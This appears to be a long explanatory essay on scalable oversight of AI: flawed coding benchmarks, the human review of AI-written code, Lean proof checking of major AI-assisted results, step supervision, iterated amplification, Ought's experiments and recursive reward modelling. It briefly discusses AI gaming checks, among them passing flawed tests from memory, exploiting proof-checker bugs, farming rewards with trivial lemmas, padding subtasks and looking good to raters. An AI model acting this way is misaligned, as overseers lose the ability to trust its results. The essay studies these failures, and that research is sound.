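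OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. For example, one problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One problem's tests came from a change that fixed three issues, but its description covered only one of them.

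Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the flawed 59.4% of the 138 audited problems would make up about 16% of the whole set. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. The three original reviewers were looking for exactly this kind of flaw, and had passed every one of these problems. The audit was better suited to finding tests that are too strict, since these make models fail. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the problems the model had solved, which the engineers did not check.

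Passing a flawed test can be a sign that a model relied on memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled a later version of the software, which contained a feature that the tests required but the description did not. It probably passed because of this memory.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement, identifying 200 as broken. Engineers, five to a task, identified 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

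The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. These tests matter most for oversight because they let incomplete work through, whereas a test that is too strict at least gets noticed when good programs fail it.

Even a fair test checks only what the code does when it runs. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which are changes proposed for the shared code. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or did not solve the original problem. The AI agents dated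 from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do.

The adjustment for noise was needed because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had merged. Maintainers consider things that tests miss, but their verdicts are less consistent than test results.

### More code than people can review

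Even a function that takes two minutes to check will go unchecked if nobody has time to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

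By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

Many human reviews left no record of the reviewer's thinking. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without commenting as before. A reviewer may read carefully and approve without commenting, but the records don't show how often this happened.

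The study measured how much people reviewed, not how accurately. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss many defects and any slow decline in how easy the code is to maintain. AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others of similar size by the same developer, and they received about 9% more comments.

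Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. Many human-written pull requests get no review either. In projects with both kinds, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix the formatting, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much people are checking.

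*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said that they gave more weight to their own reasoning than to tests or explanations before approving AI-written changes. They were also more likely to withhold approval if they were still unsure. These are good intentions, but a reviewer whose workload has doubled may not have time to act on them.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They propose that independent auditors select some of an AI developer's work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people cannot, work on it would stop until they can. The auditors would define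 a piece of work by its purpose and effect, so it might include many pull requests. The people responsible would have to understand its design as well as how the code behaves.

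## Mathematical proofs: means that can be checked exactly

Unlike a set of software tests, a mathematical proof covers all cases, and a computer can check every step if someone writes the proof in a suitable language. The steps include lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem. To someone who wants to know only whether the theorem is true, a lemma is a means, because it does not appear in the answer. Yet software can check it exactly without information about its purpose. Lemmas are therefore the strongest counterexample to the hypothesis that means are harder to check than parts.

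### One theorem, two lemmas

Take the theorem that if two whole numbers are odd, the sum of their squares is even. For example, 3² + 5² = 34. One proof uses two lemmas: the square of an odd number is odd, and the sum of two odd numbers is even. Here is an outline in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, without the proofs of the lemmas:

```lean
def odd  (n : Nat) := ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k + 1
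def even (n : Nat) := ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k

theorem odd_square : odd n → odd (n * n)
theorem odd_sum    : odd m → odd n → even (m + n)

theorem sum_of_squares (ha : odd a) (hb : odd b) : even (a * a + b * b) :=
  odd_sum (odd_square ha) (odd_square hb)
```

`Nat` stands for the whole numbers from 0 up, `∃` for "there exists" and the arrow for "implies". A number is odd if it is one more than twice some whole number. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, defines `odd` the same way in one of his own examples.

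In the first lemma, the odd number *n* can be written as 2*k* + 1. Its square is 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1, or 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, which is odd. Lean expands an argument like this into elementary steps, and its kernel, a small program at its core, checks each step against the rules of logic. The second lemma works the same way, since (2*j* + 1) + (2*k* + 1) = 2(*j* + *k* + 1), which is even.

The last line of the code combines the lemmas, and the kernel checks this step too. `odd_square` applies only to a number known to be odd, and `ha` and `hb` are the assumptions that *a* and *b* are odd. If the author had forgotten to assume that *b* is odd, there would be no `hb` to use, and the kernel would reject the line.

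The kernel therefore checks the local correctness of each lemma and the aggregation. Nobody needs to check relevance to trust the finished theorem, because a poor choice of lemma wastes time without making the proof unsound. For example, adding a pointless lemma about the squares of even numbers only makes the proof longer. Poor search terms are riskier because they can make a report wrong without anyone noticing.

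Exact checking matters most when there are many steps. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. If each theorem used had an independent 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 5%.

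### A wrong definition that passes

The kernel checks what follows from the definitions, but people have to check that the definitions match what they mean. Suppose the author thinks of an even number as "twice some number" and writes:

```lean
def even (n : Nat) := ∃ k : Rat, n = 2 * k
```

`Rat` includes fractions as well as whole numbers, so every whole number is now even. For example, 7 is even because it is twice 3.5. The text of `sum_of_squares` is unchanged, and Lean will still accept a proof of it, but the theorem is now worthless because its conclusion is true of any number.

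A failed proof can reveal a wrong definition. The author might define odd numbers by `n = 2 * k - 1`, which looks just as good. But Lean's subtraction on `Nat` replaces negative results with 0, so setting *k* to 0 makes 0 odd. The first lemma is still true, but the second is now false, since 0 + 1 is not even. An author who cannot prove the second lemma will probably look for the reason. A definition that makes the theorem too easy causes no such failure, so the author has to test it, for example by trying to prove that 7 is not even.

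People need to check only the definitions that the theorem's statement depends on. Even if a definition used only inside the proof is strange, the kernel still ensures that the final statement follows. This saves a lot of work with Fermat's Last Theorem, which is a short statement about whole numbers and powers but has a Lean proof of 13 million lines.

Other theorems depend on so many definitions that a formal proof saves a human less checking. Hartnett's *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* describes how three mathematicians had to combine more than 3,000 other definitions to define a single modern object, the perfectoid space. A theorem about perfectoid spaces would depend on all of them. Much of the checking happens through Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean, because its users test a definition every time they prove something with it.

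### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. The statement of the hypothesis was Mathlib's own, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Computers did nearly all of this work, but only people could judge whether the statement correctly expressed the hypothesis.

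Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, made further checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not assume the hypothesis itself. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that he also looked at whether other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis could be proved from it. This is the same kind of test as asking whether 7 is even.

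The checkers are software too, and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel for many years, until a short spike in 2026, after AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. He wrote one of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

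Someone who accepts the result without following the mathematics is still trusting others. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That authority is well tested, though, and nothing comparable exists for a report on blood thinners. Alpöge was in a similar position to his readers, since he admits in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* that he presented a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

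### When the paper and the code differ

Lean can also certify a theorem while leaving the published argument for it unchecked. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. A user gave a chatbot a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When the user asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that the code passed might have thought the original argument was sound.

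In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper along with Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper and the code did not match. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest lemma in the code needs five, so it is weaker. They claim only that the Lean code does not establish the paper's version, not that the paper's version is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

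Whether the mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants. If she wants only the theorem, the lemma is a means, and the weaker version was enough. If she wants to use the stronger lemma in her own work, she is treating it as part of the answer, and Lean has not checked it. The means then has an exact check and the part does not, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians were still discussing whether OpenAI's proof answered the original question, even though Lean had confirmed its logic.

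### Checking proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. In a 2019 Vice article, *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, argued that his field had come to rely too heavily on the word of senior experts. He believed that nobody, alive or dead, knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

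Putting proofs into Lean was the obvious remedy, but it took too long. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, gives an old rule of thumb of 40 hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook. He estimates that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have taken 132,800 hours of human work, assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a textbook page. OpenAI formalized the paper in 17 hours. The multiplier of 20 is a guess, but the time saved would be very large even if the multiplier were much too high.

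Before this became possible, researchers looked for ways to supervise informal reasoning one step at a time. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people read a model's solutions to competition problems and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The labellers produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model to score solutions, then had it choose the best of up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems.

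The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% when the choice was made by a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct. The two models had different training data, so the gap may not be due to the labels alone, but the model trained on step labels also did better in a smaller controlled experiment. Step labels show where a solution goes wrong, and they avoid rewarding a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, such as two mistakes that cancel out. But the labellers had to be able to follow every step, which is much harder with research mathematics. OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

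Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek gave more of the checking to AI in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). They trained one model, the verifier, to list the faults in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded the verifier mainly for matching the scores of human experts. But it could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if the faults it listed did not exist. So they had experts grade the verifier's criticisms too, and trained a second model to judge whether the alleged faults were real and justified the score.

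When the reward included the second model's judgement, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The second model also supplied the quality ratings, so part of the gain could reflect the verifier learning what that model rates highly. A third model, which learned with the verifier's help to write proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of training debate-like.

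A checker can go straight to a fault that the verifier names, but has no particular step to examine when the verifier finds none. To label proofs automatically, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each proof and passed the proof if no run produced a confirmed fault. A proof that passed could still contain a fault that every run had missed.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems and formed 372 families of related results. Many had Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that some of the results without such proofs could contain errors.

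One day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI attributed the discovery of the problems to an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

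According to the second Infobae article, from late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that Lean had not checked. Even when Lean has checked a result, somebody has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the one in the manuscript.

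Outside checking has been slow. Soon after the release, Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, considered seven relevant, and found only one with a formal check. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that one of the most striking results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, remained unverified. A number theorist whose work the proof had already simplified doubted whether anyone understood it. If the proof is wrong, the work that depends on it may fail too, as happened with the two withdrawn manuscripts that relied on a third.

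A formal check would settle whether such a result is true, but Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that Lean cannot establish that it is new or important. Some mathematicians suspected that the model had chosen certain questions itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this.

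### Valid lemmas and promising ones

A proof checker can verify a lemma, but it can't determine whether the lemma will help complete an unfinished proof. In the example about odd numbers, the author could also prove that the sum of three odd numbers is odd. The kernel would accept this lemma as well as the two useful ones, even though it doesn't help with the proof.

The finished proof used about 97% of the theorems the Fermat agents proved, but this is weak evidence that they were good at choosing lemmas. They were following a published 1995 account of a proof that mathematicians already accepted, so people had made most of the important choices decades earlier. Even so, the first attempt failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating. They succeeded after the researchers added a shared map of theorem statements that showed what to attempt next. A person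 also gave short hints about priorities, such as "Push Mazur to be done soon."

Alpöge had no such guide for the Riemann Hypothesis. By his own account, he began serious work on 6 October, tried several approaches and reached the breakthrough on 15 November. His work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. Lean could have checked any formal lemma, but it could not have determined which approach he should continue.

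Failed attempts would help people learn to judge whether a lemma is likely to be useful. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. A mathematician who reads only the 722 manuscripts sees the lemmas that helped, but cannot tell how many equally plausible ones did not.

The difference between a valid lemma and a promising one also matters for training. An AI system rewarded for every valid lemma could collect rewards indefinitely by proving that *n* + 1 is greater than *n*, then that *n* + 2 is, and so on. Rewarding only finished proofs prevents this, but the system then gets no feedback during weeks of work on a hard problem. To reward earlier progress, someone has to estimate whether a lemma will be useful, much as the doctor has to guess what a different search would have found.

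## Questions answered through sub-questions: amplification and factored cognition

Mathematicians can use Lean to check the proof of a lemma, but most questions have no such checker. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method for those questions, called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, the current AI model answers these, and the person combines the answers. Training the model on the combined answers then makes it a better assistant for harder questions.

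### Training on assisted answers

The method has four steps, which run at the same time:

1. A person takes a question and asks a sub-question that would help to answer it. The current model answers the sub-question. After a fixed number of such exchanges, the person answers the original question.
2. A second model learns from records of this work to imitate the person, both in asking sub-questions and in combining the answers.
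3. The imitator takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the current model's help.
4. The current model learns to give those answers directly, without sub-questions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and can answer only simple questions. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then split slightly harder questions into simple ones that the model can answer, the model learns to answer the harder questions too, and so on. In the paper's notation, Amplifyᴴ(*X*) is the person *H* working with several copies of the model *X*. Training can continue as long as Amplifyᴴ(*X*) does better than *X* alone, even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one.

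One of the paper's five test tasks can be pictured as a board of 64 squares, each with an arrow that sends a piece to some square, with no two arrows leading to the same one. Suppose the question is where a piece that starts on square 5 stands after 40 moves. The person first asks where it stands after 20 moves, and the model answers 17. The person then asks where a piece that starts on 17 stands after 20 moves, and the model answers 42, which is the final answer. Answers to questions about a single move come directly from the board, so they are always correct.

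A 40-move answer needs two correct 20-move answers, so errors add up, and Christiano and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy at each further level.

The other tasks included finding the shortest route through a network and adding up selected values of a function. The model learned all five almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples per task of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

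But no person took part in the experiments. A short program split the tasks, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) lists two assumptions that a test with people would need to examine, namely that a person given a piece of a task can identify its smaller components, and that a person can do very small tasks, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

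The person also has to rely on the sub-answers. Checking that 17 is right would take them 20 moves, half the original task. Their confidence comes from how the model learned to answer such questions, so a mistake it learned at one level can reach every level above.

### Seventeen and forty-two

In the board example, finding square 17 is an instrumental subtask because 17 is only a stop on the way, while finding square 42 is a component subtask because 42 is the final answer. Each takes 20 moves to check, so the component subtask is no easier to check than the instrumental one. The component subtask's relevance also depends on the instrumental one's answer. If the piece was really on 18 halfway through, asking about 17 was a mistake, even if the reply was accurate.

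Most sub-questions in the five tasks are means to an answer rather than parts of it, although Christiano and colleagues do not classify them. For the shortest route, the answer is a distance, but the program asks which point comes first along the way. It can reject a suggested point that isn't next to the start, but this test doesn't show whether an adjacent point leads the right way. To choose between two neighbouring points, the program asks the model for each one's distance to the destination and keeps the closer one. The choice therefore depends on the model's own estimates, which may also be wrong.

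The paper's most realistic example, which it sketches but does not test, compares two designs for a public transport system. The sub-questions include how often each system would be out of service, what similar projects cost, and what interest the city would pay on its debt. If the answer is just "Build the second design", it includes none of these findings. A full report would include the cost estimates as part of the answer, but the search for similar projects would still be a means to it.

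An official could check an interest rate in minutes. Choosing similar projects is more like choosing search terms, because a tram line nobody thought of cannot affect the estimate. Someone also has to decide how much construction disruption to accept for a shorter journey. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn such value judgements from how people combine the sub-answers.

### Ought's experiments with people

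Before AI models were good enough to help, Ought studied whether people could work this way. Its idea of factored cognition requires each worker to make progress on a small task without knowing much about the rest.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of multiplying 351 by 5,019. One worker asks others for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then adds the results to 5,019. If that worker forgets to add the 5,019, the total is wrong even though everyone else's answer is right. Ought also worried about failures that no one would notice because no single step looked like a mistake.

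In autumn 2018, Ought had volunteer programmers work on mathematical puzzles in relay. Each worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen the puzzle. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. On one puzzle, 41 people worked in turn, and a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end. The relay was probably less efficient than one person working alone, but Ought made no rigorous comparison. The volunteers had little practice, and 15 of the puzzles got at most five turns.

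Ought also had people answer questions by splitting them into sub-questions, but found that any interesting task required an enormous tree of them. In March 2019 it switched to splitting up the evaluation of an answer instead, partly because it expected evaluation to be easier in many cases (*What we do and why*, 2019).

Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, illustrated the idea with someone who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert says no because of the risks, and another says yes because surgery will pay for itself within ten years. The patient cannot tell which answer is better. But if the experts disagree about which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, the patient can read the posts. Reading them won't show whether they are the ten most relevant, though, and the choice of posts affects which risks the patient hears about.

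In Ought's 2019 experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or about a hundred words, so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it gave different answers, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts again gave two answers to each, and a new judge chose between them in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where.

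According to *Progress update October 2019* (2019), more than 60 people were working on the experiments, for over 150 hours a week in total. The trees still grew large when the evaluation was split up. One involved 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and ran for more than two months without producing a final answer. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but concluded that a few people would have to design them. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

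### One step of an argument at a time

In a simpler test, Ought (2020) had judges assess finished arguments. An employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The employee supported the claim with subclaims and backed each subclaim with short quotations. A second person added quotations meant to undermine each step.

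Judges who had not read the review saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true. At least four people judged each step. If their combined estimate for any step fell below a threshold, the whole claim counted as false.

With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Simpler arguments that went straight from quotations to the main claim reached 65%, but the difference could be due to chance.

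The 69% is probably too high, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the results. Judges who saw only the claim were no better than chance, but choosing the settings afterwards raised their accuracy to 55%. When the settings were instead the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy with the full arguments was also 55%. Wei Dai commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the experiments did not seem very conclusive.

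Rejecting a claim for one weak step protects against false claims but also means rejecting many true ones, because each extra step gives the judges another chance to be wrong. Ought accepted this tradeoff because it cared most about keeping false claims out.

Nine false claims passed under a less strict setting, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic view of history. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, and both seem to support the claim. The opponent could not point out the missing evidence because rebuttals had to be quotations.

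Another false claim was that the activists in a film were high-school students. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Clues that they were older, such as one having graduated from college, were scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. The judges' estimates may have been reasonable given what they saw. Showing them more of the review might have fixed this, but using better judges would not have.

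### Supervising the search or the result

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) later argued more broadly for supervising how an AI system works instead of its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen very similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for similar reasons.

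Ought argued that for long-term questions, such as the effects of a vaccine over several decades, results arrive too late to train on. It also argued that when results are available, a capable system may learn to make them look good without doing what people want. It therefore proposed dividing long tasks into short steps that make sense on their own, and training a system on human examples or ratings of each step.

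Ought's example was a review of research on iron supplements. The steps include clarifying the question, searching for papers, discarding studies that cover the wrong population or have a high risk of bias, and summarising the rest. A developer could train one model for each step. For the search step, Ought also described a compromise used in WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. The system learned which queries led to highly rated answers, so people did not have to judge the queries.

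In the report on blood thinners, this compromise would spare doctors from judging the search terms. But a search that missed an important trial could still get a high rating, and the system would then learn to repeat it. Supervising the process helps only if people can recognise a good process, and it is doubtful that they can for means like search terms.

Training may undo even a well-designed process. Ought notes that training all the steps together for the best final result can almost always improve any single measure of success, but the steps then lose their separate meanings. A step that began by discarding biased trials might end up discarding whichever trials make a report harder to read. OpenAI's step labels for mathematics are evidence that supervising steps can also improve results, but *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* says it is unknown how broadly this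 will apply outside mathematics.

Iterated amplification only partly supervises the process of answering a question. People, or models that imitate them, work through the steps to produce training answers, but the model being trained learns only from the questions and final answers. Christiano and colleagues expect that this model will generally not follow the same steps. People therefore have no steps to check when the finished model answers directly.

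### When a subtask is harder than the task

Ought's proposal assumes that people can find steps that are easier than the whole task. Participants in the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, an online post replying to Christiano, considered when this assumption would fail. Amplification can work only if learning all the subtasks is not much harder than learning the task itself. One participant suggested that predicting a property of a molecule would not meet this condition.

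Suppose a chemist knows the boiling points of 50,000 molecules and wants to predict that of a new one. A model might learn to do this from the data without any theory. Under amplification, a person who knows quantum mechanics might instead ask the model to simulate the molecule, which could be much harder to learn than a rule of thumb about boiling points. A person in 1850 would first have to ask the model to develop quantum mechanics, because the theory did not exist yet.

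The 2018 paper gives some support to this objection. Christiano and colleagues say that the model must train on all the sub-questions that come up, as well as the questions people care about. They argue that a person always finds it easier to split a task than to solve it without the model's help, but this doesn't make the simulation any easier for the model.

A reply in the same discussion was that predicting the property does not require quantum mechanics. Amplification should find whatever structure lets the model make the prediction. A vast tree of sub-questions could solve the problem, but a model that has to learn the answers at each level will get stuck on some branches. Sometimes the result will be an opaque rule that happens to predict well, and people will need a separate argument that it is safe to use.

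For boiling points, this reply is fairly convincing. The chemist can set aside 1,000 of the measured molecules, train a model on the rest, and test it on those 1,000. But then the measurements provide the supervision, and the sub-questions contribute little. The objector drew a similar conclusion and suggested training such predictors directly on data, then letting the person use them as tools. The other participant agreed that this could happen, but thought there were more natural ways to combine the two.

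The reply is much weaker when there is nothing to measure, because it explains how a model could make good predictions but not how people could tell that they were good. If the chemist wants to know whether a new drug will cause harm after 30 years of use, no one can test an opaque rule against the outcome in time. The same participant said that amplification probably needs to reproduce or verify most of the work that a trained model does implicitly, so that people can oversee it. This brings back the original difficulty, because verifying the rule may require the theory that the model didn't need.

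### Twelve reservations for one dinner

Iterated amplification also depends on people to split tasks, or at least to show how. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) consider this hard to scale to complex tasks and propose training a more capable AI, the planner, to do the splitting. An AI of roughly human ability solves and judges the subtasks, and the planner combines the solutions. Developers regularly retrain the human-level AI on human feedback to keep up with changes in human values.

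The proposal assumes that aligned pieces will make an aligned whole, which Mai and colleagues call the part-to-complete generalisation hypothesis. They illustrate how it could fail with an AI agent that books a restaurant for a group. The three subtasks are to ask one person for their preferred restaurants, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table. If the agent does these in the right order, it makes one reservation. But it could book every restaurant that each person names, and only then look for one they all like. If four friends name three restaurants each, it makes 12 reservations, even though it carries out each subtask well.

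The planner's reward would include a score from a verifier that checks whether the complete solution is correct. This might not help with the dinner, because the 12 reservations would pass if the verifier checks only that the group has a table at a restaurant everyone likes.

Mai and colleagues suggest restricting how the planner can combine pieces. For example, a ban on putting one loop inside another would block their faulty program. But the agent could still make the same 12 reservations by using one loop to list all the preferences and a second to book every restaurant on the list. They also propose showing the human-level AI a summary of the complete solution. The summary "Book all preferred restaurants, then choose one" would expose the problem, but "Find and book a restaurant everyone likes" would not, so someone would have to check the summary too.

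Another suggestion is to avoid overly simple subtasks, which move the complexity into the step that combines them. The reward in their sketch could push the planner toward simpler subtasks, because it adds up the scores for all the pieces. A planner could get a higher reward by cutting a task into ten approved pieces than into five. Explorer-Zero looked for similar padding and did not find it, but its reward and tasks were different. Averaging the scores instead would remove this incentive.

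The proposal also assumes that a human-level AI with the right values already exists and that it judges different pieces by consistent standards. Mai and colleagues expect the planner to understand the intent behind each piece's approval and apply it to the whole. They present no experiment to test this, and their project page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, lists only the position paper and a talk as outputs.

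They do suggest testing it by training the planner with a non-expert's feedback on the pieces, then evaluating its complete solutions on tasks that experts can judge. In the dinner example, the expert would need to see the full list of reservations as well as the table the group got.

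## Critiques and other help for the judge: recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling splits up only the work of judging an answer, while iterated amplification splits up the work of producing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* for tasks whose results people cannot evaluate alone. A result may be too technical, as with machine code, or its effects may take years to appear, as when scientists introduce a new gene into an ecosystem.

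### Helpers for the judge

In ordinary reward modelling, an agent trains to earn high scores from a reward model that has learned to predict people's ratings. The recursive version adds helpers:

1. A person trains a first agent on a helper task that the person can evaluate alone, such as listing the spelling mistakes in a text.
2. The first agent helps the person rate the results of a second agent, which does a harder task.
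3. If the second agent's task is also to help with evaluation, it can help the person rate a third agent, and so on.

Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take too long, so a helper summarises the plot, checks the spelling and grammar, describes how the characters develop, and judges how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do this work, though few could write a good novel. For an agent that does research, the helper assesses whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper is clear, interesting, new and faithful to the results.

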